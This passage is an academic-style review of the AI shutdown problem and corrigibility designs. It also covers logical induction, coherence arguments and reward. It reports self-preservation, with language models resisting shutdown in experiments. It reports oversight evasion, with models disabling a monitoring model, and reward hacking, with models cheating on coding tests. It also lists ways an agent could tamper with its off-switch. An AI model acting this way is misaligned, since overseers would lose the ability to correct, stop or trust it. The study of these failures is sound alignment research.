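Soares and colleagues proved that both results in the example hold generally. If shutdown is worth little enough, the agent will take any action that makes a press less likely, even one that makes normal operation somewhat worse. If shutdown is worth enough, the agent will give something up to make a press more likely. In the example, valuing shutdown at exactly 10 removes both incentives, but a change in circumstances can bring one back. If the agent wins a lottery and normal operation becomes worth 1,000, it again has a reason to prevent a press.

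### Utility indifference

Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010) had proposed a compensation that keeps the balance. Armstrong imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. The AI could respond by seizing the explosives, the detonator or the person, so he looked for a way to make it indifferent to the explosion.

In the version that Soares and colleagues studied, an agent that shuts down receives the utility of shutdown plus a compensation *f*, which depends on the action *a* it took beforehand:

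*f*(*a*) = E[ *U*<sub>N</sub> | no press, *a* ] − E[ *U*<sub>S</sub> | press, *a* ]

*U*<sub>N</sub> is the utility of normal operation, *U*<sub>S</sub> is the utility of shutdown, and E is an average. In the example, the compensation is 10 − 4 = 6. Leaving the button alone now yields ½ × 10 + ½ × (4 + 6) = 10, the same as disabling it. After the lottery win, the compensation rises to 996. Soares and colleagues proved that this agent shuts down when someone presses the button and won't accept any loss in normal operation just to change the probability of a press.

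But the agent also has no reason to keep the button working. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, a reference article on the method, lists making the agent want to preserve the switch among the method's aims, but the compensation does not achieve this. Suppose the agent is writing software for construction machines. Including code that makes the machines halt on a shutdown command lowers the value of normal operation from 10 to 9.9. Without the code, the machines would keep running unsupervised after a shutdown, which lowers the value of shutdown from 4 to −100. If the agent includes the code, it gets 9.9 in normal operation and 4 + 5.9 = 9.9 if someone shuts it down. If it leaves the code out, it gets 10 in normal operation and −100 + 110 = 10 if someone shuts it down. It therefore leaves the code out, and would do so however little the code reduced the value of normal operation and however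 much damage the machines could do, because the compensation always offsets the loss from shutdown.

The formula also gives the agent a reason to press its own button. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. An agent that only watches the coin expects 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the average value of normal operation, given no press, is 10. The compensation gives the agent this same 10 after tails, so it builds the arm. Soares and colleagues thought a different way of calculating the average might fix this.

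They were less hopeful about the construction machines, where the requirements conflict. An agent that acts exactly like a maximizer of *U*<sub>N</sub> until someone presses the button cannot accept even a tiny loss of *U*<sub>N</sub> to keep itself stoppable. Read strictly, the fifth requirement contradicts the fourth whenever building obedient machines yields less *U*<sub>N</sub> than building disobedient ones. We can avoid the contradiction by taking "otherwise" to mean "after meeting the first four requirements", but this leaves open how much of its resources the agent should devote to staying stoppable. It cannot be all of them, since an agent with those instructions might do nothing but test its button over and over. This reading replaces a contradiction with vagueness, as the Aristotelian did when he escaped Galileo's contradiction by saying that two stones joined by a string are still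 two bodies.

### Thornley's three theorems

Soares and colleagues suggested that a solution might have to abandon utility maximization. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, showed that this would not be enough, because agents that meet much weaker conditions have the same problem. He asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. This is narrower than corrigibility, since it leaves out the requirements about repairs and successors.

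In the setting of the First Theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, and its choice affects only the probability of a press. The theorem has six assumptions:

- *Option set independence:* which of two prospects the agent prefers does not depend on what else is available.
- *Transitivity:* if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
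- *Better chances:* it prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y.
- *Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries:* moving probability between things it is indifferent about makes no difference to it.
- *Backward induction:* it thinks at least one step ahead, and predicts what it would then choose.
- *Indifference to attempted button manipulation:* it does not care, in itself, whether it has tampered with the button.

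Such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects without one to what it expects after one, and will reliably try to cause a press if its preference is reversed. Because the agent doesn't mind tampering as such, its three actions differ for it only in how likely they make a press, so it chooses the one that makes its preferred outcome most likely.

This theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but the Second Theorem suggests that such agents are rare. It keeps option set independence and transitivity and adds *completeness*, which means that for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. In Thornley's example, an agent can discover between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one, which gives 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. The agent prefers more facts to fewer in runs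 of equal length. If it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with four, it must prefer a long run with five facts to that short run. It can therefore be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run, so it has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs.

The Third Theorem assumes completeness, transitivity, option set independence, and that the agent cares only about how well it does at each step and when shutdown comes. If such an agent is patient enough to give up something now for more later, it will in some cases also give up something now to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed later. Suppose the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and does not mind whether an empty step comes before a shutdown. It will then sacrifice the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown at the second step and discover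 101. More patient agents will sacrifice more. Since a useful agent must be patient and distinguish better results from worse ones, Thornley concludes that the qualities that make an agent useful also tend to make it hard to shut down.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects to the assumption about button manipulation. Thorstad's dog prefers to eat something foul, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI system might prefer to keep running until people ask it to stop, and then prefer to stop. The request is evidence that something has gone wrong, and a system that cares about people's wishes will care whether it has defied them.

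Thornley had considered training agents to dislike tampering, but doubted that this could give much assurance, because an agent can tamper in so many ways. It could hide its behaviour, make threats, create a decoy button or enlist other agents. Developers who trained against some of these could not tell whether the agent had learned a general aversion or a list of specific ones, or whether the aversion would hold when the agent had an unusually good opportunity to tamper. The disagreement is therefore more about how well training can instil an attitude than about the theorem.

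The evidence from language models is mixed. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues had thirteen models solve maths problems, and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, kept themselves running in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up by Google DeepMind researchers, explaining how to comply eliminated the resistance in all three models tested. So most of these models had something like the dog's conditional preference, at least when people made the request very clear. But Thornley is worried about high-stakes cases, and the models had little at stake in these experiments.

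### Incomplete preferences

To build an agent that leaves its shutdown button alone, designers must make it violate at least one of Thornley's assumptions. Thornley chooses to give up completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences can have a gap between two prospects, meaning that it prefers neither and still prefers neither when one improves slightly. If the agent were indifferent, any improvement would break the tie. People seem to have such gaps. Someone torn between careers in law and music will usually still be torn after the law firm offers another hundred dollars a year.

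Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution* applies this to the length of an agent's run, and *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) develops it further. The agent should have preferences only between runs of the same length. Suppose that the earlier agent, which gets 10 from normal operation and 4 from shutdown, can tamper with the button. Tampering lowers either payoff by 1 and reduces the chance of a press from a half to a tenth. An expected-utility maximizer tampers, because doing so raises its expected utility from 7 to 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 3 = 8.4. For Thornley's agent, leaving the button alone is better both in long runs (10 rather than 9) and in short runs (4 rather than 3). The agent gives no weight to the fact that tampering makes a long run more likely.

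*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* explains that this agent could still be useful because its preferences among runs of equal length lead it to pursue its goals effectively. According to Thorstad, Cullen and colleagues have since trained agents of this kind in small grid worlds, where the agents collected coins and could press a button that made the game longer. The researchers measured usefulness by the coins an agent collected, as a share of the most it could have collected in a game of that length, and neutrality by how evenly it spread its choices over the possible lengths. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

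Thorstad points out that this is not what people ordinarily mean by "usefulness." Suppose that pressing the button adds three steps to a two-step game and puts a second coin within reach. A standard agent presses it and collects both coins, while a neutral agent presses it only half the time. Even if we place a thousand coins in the longer game, the neutral agent still presses it only half the time. This is a problem for a robot that ought to recharge its battery before it runs out. But an agent that always took the thousand coins would prolong its own operation whenever it gained by doing so, which is what Thornley wants to prevent. The example also shows that neutrality is weaker than the second requirement, since a neutral agent delays the end half the time when it loses nothing by doing so.

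Another objection is that an agent with incomplete preferences can be exploited. Suppose an agent is about to have a long run with five facts and accepts a swap for a short run with four, since it has no preference between them. It then accepts a swap for a long run with four facts, which is worse than what it started with. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* answers with a choice rule under which incomplete preferences never force an agent into such a loss.

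### Hudson's corrigibility transformation

Hudson thinks that Thornley's approach falls short for a different reason. After a shutdown command, an agent may have a one-in-a-million chance of continuing to run. Thornley's agent judges long runs without regard to how likely they are, so it may act as if it were certain to keep running. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) keeps complete preferences and instead gives up the assumption that the agent chooses its actions for their consequences.

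The method first lets the agent refuse any update to its goal without penalty, and Hudson counts shutdown as an update. The agent then has nothing to gain from blocking updates in ways that carry a penalty, although letting it refuse looks like the opposite of corrigibility. Next, each action earns an immediate reward equal to what the original goal would yield in total *if the agent refused all updates*. The agent receives this reward whether it refuses or accepts. Finally, choosing to accept earns a small bonus, which the agent gets whether or not an update arrives, so it has no reason to provoke one. The agent is also myopic, meaning it cares only about the reward for its present choice.

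In the running example, suppose again that disabling the button reduces the agent's reward by 1. Under the original goal, leaving the button alone and refusing shutdown is worth 10, disabling the button is worth 9, and leaving it alone and accepting shutdown is worth 7. With a bonus of 1, the transformed rewards are 11 for leaving the button alone and accepting, 10 for disabling it and accepting, 10 for leaving it alone and refusing, and 9 for disabling it and refusing. The agent therefore leaves the button alone and accepts shutdown, as the programmers wanted.

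Hudson proves that this works for every goal that places no intrinsic value on its own survival. The transformed agent acts as it would if its goal were certain to survive every update, and it performs as well as the original until the first update request. One condition is that the environment responds to the agent's actions and not to its goal. Hudson also proves that, if agents have a rich enough choice of actions, any goal that lets people interrupt an action midway must ignore the consequences of actions. An extended version penalizes creating incorrigible agents, but it assumes that someone can already list the actions that would create them.

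In Hudson's first experiment, agents had to cross a tile that triggered a shutdown request nine times out of ten. Agents trained with the transformation accepted shutdown in 89% and 92% of runs in two versions of the world, which is about as often as possible. Agents trained with four other methods accepted it in at most 10% of runs. One of these methods gave four times as much reward for shutting down as for reaching the goal. Another removed the ability to refuse, and most of those agents made a detour to a button that blocked the requests.

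Hudson also gave three language models coding problems that they could pass only by cheating. The models knew that a second model was monitoring their reasoning and would shut them down if it detected a plan to cheat. When they learned that they could switch the monitor off, they did so 73% of the time, but this fell to 1% when Hudson described the transformed goal in the prompt. They still cheated about 92% of the time, so they were easier to stop but no more honest about the tests. The result is encouraging but hard to interpret, because Hudson didn't test models that were simply told to leave the monitor alone. It shows that models can follow a description of the goal, but it doesn't show that training would give them the goal.

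The transformation also inherits a weakness from utility indifference. Suppose the button will stop working unless the agent gives up 0.1 of reward to maintain it. The agent's reward depends on what the original goal would yield if the agent refused all updates, and an agent that refuses all updates has no use for a button. The agent therefore gets 9.9 plus the bonus if it maintains the button and 10 plus the bonus if it doesn't, so it lets the button decay. Hudson concedes something close to this, noting that an agent may prevent shutdown as a side effect of other actions and that the method does not discourage ways of blocking updates that require no sacrifice of reward.

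### Nayebi's five utilities

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues that safe agents need three departures from the standard model. With non-Archimedean utilities, no amount of one good can make up for even the smallest loss of another. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses a finite version of this idea.

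Nayebi proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five requirements in every environment where the agent can shut itself down, can tamper with its own rewards, and can earn reward in states that people consider catastrophic. He instead proposes five separate utilities. From heaviest to lightest, they are for waiting for human approval, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Since the value of the task has an upper limit, the weights can be set so that the task never outweighs safety. Suppose that waiting has a weight of 1 and the task a weight of 0.01. An agent that waits for approval scores 1 on the first utility, and one that acts without it scores −1. If normal operation is worth 10 and shutdown 4, an agent that acts without approval gains at most 0.06 from the task and loses 2 from not waiting.

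Nayebi proves that the best policy in a one-round game is always to wait, tell the truth and avoid irreversible effects, and that small errors in learning the utilities lead to a small probability of failure. The paper includes no experiments.

Nayebi's agent maximizes the sum of the five weighted utilities, so it still maximizes expected utility with a single function. It escapes the impossibility result because this function rewards deference directly, which in Thornley's terms means giving up indifference to button manipulation. The one-round game also helps because it has no action for tampering with rewards, and much of the result depends on such an action.

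Soares and colleagues had rejected something similar. They argued that an agent penalized for deception still has a reason to deceive, and will look for forms of deception that the penalties do not cover. If a toaster burns the bread, they wrote, we should not add a cooling element to compete with the heating coil. Nayebi's proof leaves room for such deception. Where several true messages are equally safe, the agent chooses the one that leads to the highest task utility, given how the human will respond. In the example, it would pick whichever truths make people least likely to shut it down. The second utility also penalizes any change in whether the off-switch works, so an agent would lose as much by repairing a broken switch as by breaking a working one.

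Longer tasks are harder, because an agent might accept a penalty now for the sake of many rewards later. To rule this out, Nayebi needs the agent to discount the future steeply, which is Thornley's trade-off between patience and shutdown again. The discount factor is the number by which an agent multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. Nayebi's appendix requires it to be below about a third, unless developers cap the rewards. The true limit is lower, because the margin that protects against irreversible effects is at most the fourth weight, the smallest of the four safety weights, yet it must exceed a bound on later rewards that includes all four. Together with Nayebi's other conditions, this puts the limit below a tenth. At a tenth, a reward two steps away counts for 1% of an immediate one, compared with 90% at the factor of 0.95 used in Hudson's grid worlds.

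Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent, such as one that hackers have modified, will ever violate corrigibility, but checking its behaviour over a limited number of steps is feasible.

### An internal or an external problem

In Laudan's terms, the conflict between the fourth and fifth requirements is an internal conceptual problem. On the strict reading, maximizing *U*<sub>N</sub> is itself one of the requirements, and no outside theorem is needed to show that it rules out spending resources on obedient machines.

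The second and third requirements, by contrast, contradict nothing on the list. A contradiction arises only when we add a premise about what the agent cares about. Soares and colleagues made that premise part of their theory by assuming an expected-utility maximizer, so for them this problem is also internal. For an engineer who adopts only the five requirements, the same contradiction is an external problem, because the requirements conflict with decision theory.

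But Thornley's First Theorem does not assume expected utility maximization, and Nayebi's agent maximizes expected utility and still waits for approval, so expected utility is not really the premise that causes the conflict. The requirements conflict with an agent that cares how things turn out but not at all about its own part in stopping people from correcting it. How far capable AI systems will fit that description is a question for other theories.

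### Finding, explaining and removing the inconsistency

One case in which the requirements cannot all hold is enough to show that they are inconsistent, and Soares and colleagues had several. Proving the conditions under which the inconsistency arises is harder but more useful. Thornley identified assumptions that are together sufficient for it, so designers who want to avoid it must reject at least one. They still have to work out which rejection would work. The First Theorem would not apply to an agent that could not think one step ahead, for example, but that agent would be useless.

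Removing the inconsistency requires describing an agent that meets every requirement, much as logicians prove a set of axioms consistent by describing something that satisfies them all. For each design in the running example, the table shows whether the agent would give up some normal utility to prevent a button press, to cause one, or to keep a working button from failing. An asterisk marks an answer that follows from the design but that its author does not state.

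| Design | Prevent a press | Cause a press | Keep the button working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown worth 4 | yes | no | no* |
| Shutdown worth 12 | no | yes | yes* |
| Shutdown worth 4, plus compensation | only to manage the news | only to manage the news | no |
| Preferences only between runs of equal length | no | no | no* |
| Corrigibility transformation | no | no | no* |
| Five weighted utilities | no | no | yes* |

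Only the last design has the right answer in every column, because it requires human approval for everything the agent does. That is a large concession on the fifth requirement, since people want capable agents partly to avoid approving each step. Thornley's and Hudson's designs are less restrictive, but they solve a smaller problem than the one Soares and colleagues set. Thornley acknowledges this, noting that their definition of corrigibility includes repairing the button. So researchers have removed the inconsistency only from weaker versions of the requirements, and no one has yet designed an agent that maintains its own off-switch and can work without needing approval for each step.

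## Conflict between ideas about AI agents and other theories or worldviews

Most designs for a corrigible agent assume that the agent can calculate the expected utility of each action. To do this, it needs probabilities that obey the standard laws, but no computer can reason as well as those laws require. This is an external problem in Laudan's sense, because it comes from a conflict between a theory about AI agents and results from another field, not from the requirements of corrigibility themselves. Other ideas about AI agents are in tension with decision theory, with the way developers train networks, with machine learning's standards of evidence, and with broader views of what machines are for.

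### Probability theory and the limits of computers

*Logical Induction*, by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), illustrates the clash with the 87,653rd digit of π. Suppose the digit is a 7 but we have not calculated it. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. A mathematical truth follows from anything, so "the digit is a 7" follows from "1 + 1 = 2". A reasoner who obeys the laws must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If we were unsure about a hidden coin, we could look at it and update. But we are unsure of the digit only because we haven't finished calculating, and the theory doesn't allow for that kind of uncertainty.

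Philosophers call this assumption logical omniscience, and the statistician I. J. Good had noticed the difficulty by 1950. Logicians who study knowledge face a version of the same problem. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) describes solving it as balancing idealization against the logical abilities that a model gives its agents.

Logical omniscience is impossible for computers, even if it might be a harmless idealization for human reasoners, like a frictionless plane. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) proved that no program can assign probabilities to all the sentences of arithmetic so that every theorem gets probability 1 and the probabilities of provably incompatible sentences add up. If there were such a program, we could go through the sentences one at a time and write down either the sentence or its negation, always choosing one that keeps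 the list's probability above zero. At least one of them must do so, because the probabilities of the two possible extended lists add up to the probability of the list so far. The resulting infinite list would be consistent and would settle every question in arithmetic. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no program can produce such a list.

Nothing can be both a computer and an ideal probabilistic reasoner about arithmetic, so the conflict is a contradiction, the strongest grade of tension. This matters for alignment because an AI system that predicts what a program will do, or reasons about its own code, is reasoning about mathematical facts that it often lacks the computing resources to calculate.

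### The logical induction criterion

Some earlier proposals let a reasoner break the laws of probability until it has proved the relevant implication, without specifying which probabilities it should assign in the meantime. Garrabrant, Soares and their colleagues answered this question by treating probabilities as prices in a market.

A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. On day *n* the reasoner lists a price for each sentence and must buy or sell at that price. A slow deductive process, such as a theorem prover, releases more proved sentences every day. The traders are programs that place orders based on the prices, and each must produce its strategy for day *n* in time polynomial in *n*.

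A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are unlimited. These include every gain or loss the trader could have on any day, under any labelling of sentences as true or false that fits what the prover has released by then. The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. Garrabrant and colleagues call a reasoner that meets this criterion a logical inductor.

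Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader has never had more than $5 at risk and makes 50 cents every day from then on, so it exploits the market. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the prover will show that at least one of two sentences is true, but never which one. A trader who buys ten shares of each, at 20 and 30 cents, pays $5 for holdings worth at least $10.

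The amount a trader buys or sells must change continuously with the price, without sudden jumps. This requirement handles the paradox posed by the sentence "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents today". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and traders should buy. Otherwise it is false and they should sell. If a trader switches abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, the reasoner has no stable price to list. A continuous trader who buys at low prices and sells at high prices must trade nothing at some price in between, and the reasoner can list that price.

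The main theorem is that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process, and the proof constructs one. Each day the algorithm adds another trader to a combined "trading firm", in which every trader appears with many different budgets and with weights that shrink quickly enough to limit the firm's total losses to $2. It then searches for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. If any single efficient trader could exploit these prices, the firm would exploit them too, because the other traders could cost it only $2. The firm can't exploit these prices, so no such trader exists.

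The criterion also implies that the price of each sentence converges, since otherwise a trader could keep buying a share when its price was low and selling it when its price was high. The final prices obey all the laws of probability. Well before prices converge, they reflect patterns that the prover has not confirmed. If an efficient program generates a series of theorems, one for each day, the inductor's price for each day's theorem approaches $1, however long the proofs are. If the digits of π are hard to predict, its price for "the *n*th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) also emphasize, in a shorter presentation of the same work, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, that logical inductors come to trust their own reasoning.

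### What remains of the conflict with probability theory

Nobody can use the logical induction algorithm in practice. Its inventors wrote that logical inductors have "abysmal runtime", and they proved that no computable formula gives the day by which the price of a provable sentence will have risen to any chosen level below $1. With such a formula, we could decide whether any sentence has a proof by searching for a proof while watching for a missed deadline. An unprovable sentence would eventually miss a deadline, because its price settles below $1. No program can decide provability, so no such formula exists. Nor can anyone direct the algorithm to work on a particular conjecture.

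Mercier and colleagues sharply criticize methods that succeed only in the limit. They show that a program can make successive guesses that converge on coherent probabilities, but the program never indicates how close its current guess is, and for finite beings "a miss here is as good as a mile". They do not mention logical induction, but the same criticism applies to its final prices. Its earlier prices do somewhat better because the criterion makes them follow patterns long before the proofs arrive, though even this guarantee holds only from some unspecified day onward.

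Mercier and colleagues end by asking for a computable probability function that learns logic, and suggest letting it consider inconsistent sets of sentences. The 2016 construction already did roughly this, since a labelling counts as possible until the prover's output rules it out.

The theorems about computation could not change, so the contradiction was resolved by changing the theory of rational belief, which now requires only what some computer can do. Logical inductors are still unusable in practice. Garrabrant and colleagues hoped that useful approximations would follow, as they had from Ray Solomonoff's equally unusable ideal of prediction. Its basic idea of consulting many predictors and rewarding the accurate ones is now common in machine learning. They called whether logical induction would lead to similar approximations an empirical question that nobody had tested. The result also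 covers only beliefs, because a logical inductor does not make decisions.

### Money pumps and expected utility

The criterion weakens an old requirement of decision theory, that nobody should be able to guarantee a profit at a rational agent's expense. Alignment researchers had used that requirement to support a much broader conclusion about AI.

A money pump is a series of trades that an agent accepts willingly and that leaves it worse off by its own standards. The essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes somebody who wastes a lot of time on taxi rides because of circular preferences about which city to be in. Suppose this person would pay $20 to go from Berkeley to San Francisco, $20 to go on to San Jose, and $20 to go from there to Berkeley. After three rides, the person has spent $60 to return to Berkeley and would pay for the same rides again. We can't assign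 each city a number that fits these preferences, because each would need a higher number than the one before it. Any consistent ranking would stop the waste, and the essay stresses that this reasoning does not favour any particular city.

The argument about AI generalizes from cases like this one:

1. By certain "coherence theorems", any agent that we cannot represent as maximizing expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is worse for it in some respect and better in none.
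2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not choose such strategies.
3. So we will be able to represent sufficiently advanced AI systems as maximizing expected utility.

People who use the argument usually add that such systems will tend to gather resources and resist shutdown.

Rohin Shah objected that the conclusion is empty, because some utility function fits whatever a system does. For example, the taxi rider might value riding in circles highly, and would then be maximizing expected utility and losing nothing of value.

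We can block this by saying that only the person's location and money count. The rides are then a real loss, and the conclusion does exclude something. But we added this restriction ourselves, and no theorem shows which things an AI system will care about.

Grace (2021) replied to Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Such a force is weaker than a proof that agents will be goal-directed. An agent with rough and partly inconsistent aims may notice that the inconsistency makes it lose things it wants, and may then make its aims more consistent and pursue them more steadily. This is plausible for a person who sees the taxi bills from travelling in circles. For an AI system, it depends on how much is lost through the inconsistency and on whether the system or its developers notice.

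### Are there coherence theorems?

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley disputed the first premise. He checked the results that people cite for it and found that none of them states it.

| Result | What it establishes | What the argument still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem | We can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms | A reason why breaking an axiom leads to losses |
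| Savage's theorem | Much the same, but it derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | The same reason |
| Dutch book argument | Bets that lose for certain can tempt an agent exactly when its degrees of belief break the laws of probability | A step from beliefs to preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is not dominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for probabilities that rule nothing out | A reason to expect complete and transitive preferences, which the theorem assumes |

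Two of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms are completeness and transitivity, which also appear in Thornley's shutdown theorems. The third, independence, requires that an agent who prefers X to Y also prefers a gamble on X to the same gamble with Y in place of X. The fourth, continuity, requires that no outcome be so good or so bad that any chance of it, however small, outweighs everything else.

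Completeness is the weak point in the money-pump case for the axioms. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four axioms in 2022, but his arguments for the other three assume completeness. His argument for completeness uses a pair of swaps, like the objection to Thornley's shutdown design. Suppose an agent swaps a Fabergé egg and a dollar for its long-lost wedding album, and then swaps the album for the egg alone. It has no preference between the two sides of either swap, so it may accept both and lose a dollar, even if it knew about both offers from the start.

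Thornley points out that the agent's preferences never force it to accept. It can follow a policy of not choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. So after giving up the egg and the dollar, it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album.

This policy never makes an agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive and it can think ahead. Suppose the policy did force the agent to take C when it preferred B, because B was worse than some option A that it had turned down. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. An agent that thinks ahead would have seen that both remaining options were worse than A and taken A in the first place.

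In the comments on *There are no coherence theorems*, one reader objected that the title is wrong and that Thornley needed a stronger case against completeness. The complaint about the title has some merit. If a coherence theorem is any result that links avoiding some kind of loss to having some kind of consistency, then the Dutch book and complete class results both qualify. But the argument about AI has to show that avoiding losses requires maximizing expected utility, and none of the cited results shows this. As for completeness, the argument's supporters claimed that advanced systems would have complete preferences, so they bear the burden of proof.

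Under this policy, an agent that has turned down the egg plus the dollar must refuse the egg alone from then on, as if it preferred the album. An agent that has turned down many options may come to behave much like one with complete preferences. The extent of this effect matters for Thornley's own shutdown proposal, which depends on the agent's preferences staying incomplete.

Many alignment researchers believed that decision theory gave them a reason to expect advanced systems to maximize expected utility. Shah and Thornley showed that it doesn't without further assumptions. Decision theory is compatible with advanced systems that maximize expected utility and with ones that don't, so in Laudan's terms the problem is missing support. The expectation may still be right, but the reason for it has to come from somewhere else, such as how developers build these systems.

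### Reward and what training does with it

Developers often train networks by reinforcement learning, in which a number called the reward records how well the network has done. Much of the worry about reward tampering rests on the inference that a network trained this way will want reward. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, summarizes the worry as the possibility that an agent will interfere with its reward function to maximize reward.

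The alignment researcher Alex Turner disputed the inference in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. In the most common methods, the network chooses an action, the environment returns a reward, and the training procedure changes the network's parameters to make that action more likely, by an amount proportional to the reward. Reward is a multiplier in this update, and the network need not represent it or seek it. Turner compares reward to a chisel that shapes the network's habits of thought.

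In a toy example, a network picks up a coin half the time, walks into a wall almost half the time, and tampers with its reward counter once in 1,000 tries. The coin earns a reward of 1, the wall earns nothing, and tampering would earn 1,000. If the network picks up the coin, the standard update with a learning rate of 1 raises the probability of picking up the coin from 50% to 73% and lowers the probability of tampering from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,130. The reward for tampering doesn't affect this update because the network didn't try tampering.

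If the network had tampered even once, however, the same update would have made tampering almost certain from then on. Turner's conclusion therefore depends on what a network tries during training. It also doesn't apply to programs that predict the reward of each action and choose the highest, because their developers made predicted reward the target. Whether it applies to language models is harder to say, because their training data includes a great deal about how developers train language models. A model could therefore guess what earns reward and aim for it without ever having tampered with anything. The models in Hudson's coding experiment usually cheated, but either wanting a high score or having a trained habit of getting tests to pass would explain that.

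The conflict here is what Laudan calls implausibility, and it arises only for some kinds of training. The way these methods work makes it less likely that a network will seek reward for its own sake, but does not rule it out. Turner showed that "training selects for high reward" does not imply "the network pursues reward". Finding out what a given network does pursue requires experiments.

### Machine learning's demand for experiments

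Many machine learning researchers would say that alignment research should have started with experiments. Their field has done extremely well by building things and measuring them. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes conceptual rigor (clear terms), epistemic rigor (scientific understanding) and operational rigor (reliable performance), and explains this success by arguing that modern deep learning has advanced mainly through operational rigor.

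This works because researchers can use the same number both to judge a system and to improve it. They choose a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a score, then keep the changes that raise the score and drop the rest. They don't have to know why a change helped. Doctors can't work this way, for practical and ethical reasons, and theory guides most improvements in physics and traditional engineering.

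AI systems have improved without an agreed definition of intelligence, which is a problem for the view that clear concepts have to come first. The workshop proposal that gave artificial intelligence its name didn't define intelligence. One later collection lists about 70 definitions, and researchers still disagree about whether current systems are intelligent. A researcher who trusts measured performance because of this history will see little reason to spend years defining "optimization".

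Nguyen thinks alignment reverses the priority. Capability concerns what a system can do, which a benchmark can sample. Alignment also concerns what a system must not do, including in conditions unlike its training, and benchmarks are weak at testing this. In one well-known study, image classifiers recognized cows much better on grass than on a beach, because they had partly learned to recognize grass. Chatbots trained on people's approval learn to agree with people at the expense of the truth. Nguyen concludes that preventing catastrophic harm requires knowing whether a system has adopted the intended objective and having a principled account of what goes wrong when it hasn't.

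This is a good argument against relying only on benchmarks, but a weaker one for deconfusion, because the cow example came from an experiment and researchers could find the fault without first defining "cow". Nguyen also says that conceptual work alone cannot determine whether AI systems reason or understand, and claims only that it makes disagreements more precise. On this view, researchers need both concepts and experiments, and an institute that spent years on concepts alone would still be open to criticism.

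Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) defend doing conceptual work first more directly in *Position*, where they argue that the phrase "AI alignment" covers competing aims. They consider the objection that they should have supported this with surveys or citation counts. Roytburg and Miller had counted citations and found that researchers on AI ethics and AI safety mostly cite their own group. Jha and colleagues reply that such a count shows there are two communities, but that somebody has to work out what the communities' aims are to tell whether they conflict.

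The reply is right about that question, but it defends a fairly modest kind of conceptual work, which ends in something others can measure. Hartley and Le Sage likewise offered to have their theories of unseen particles judged by their consequences. Deconfusion researchers often ask for more than this, because many of their results have no consequences that anyone could check.

The demand for experiments leaves the work on corrigibility and logical induction without an accepted way to gain support. This is one of the circumstances on Laudan's 1981 list, even though the demand doesn't contradict anything in the work itself. The conflict is unresolved. Hartley and Le Sage's side eventually prevailed because unseen causes such as atoms turned out to explain a great deal, but conceptual work on alignment has had no comparable success.

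### Instrumental goals in an Aristotelian worldview

Fourie writes about instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown, which are useful for almost any other goal. Alignment researchers expect any capable system to have these goals, so they study how to keep systems interruptible. But they also describe the goals as failures that better techniques should eliminate. Fourie thinks the tension between these views persists because nobody has asked what kind of thing an instrumental goal is, and looks to Aristotle for an answer.

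Aristotle held that natural things contain the source of their own characteristic changes, as when an acorn grows into an oak, and that artefacts do not. A wooden bed burns because it is wood, but nothing about wood is directed toward sleep. The bed's purpose comes from the people who make and use it. Fourie counts AI systems as artefacts, with ends that people impose through design, training and deployment.

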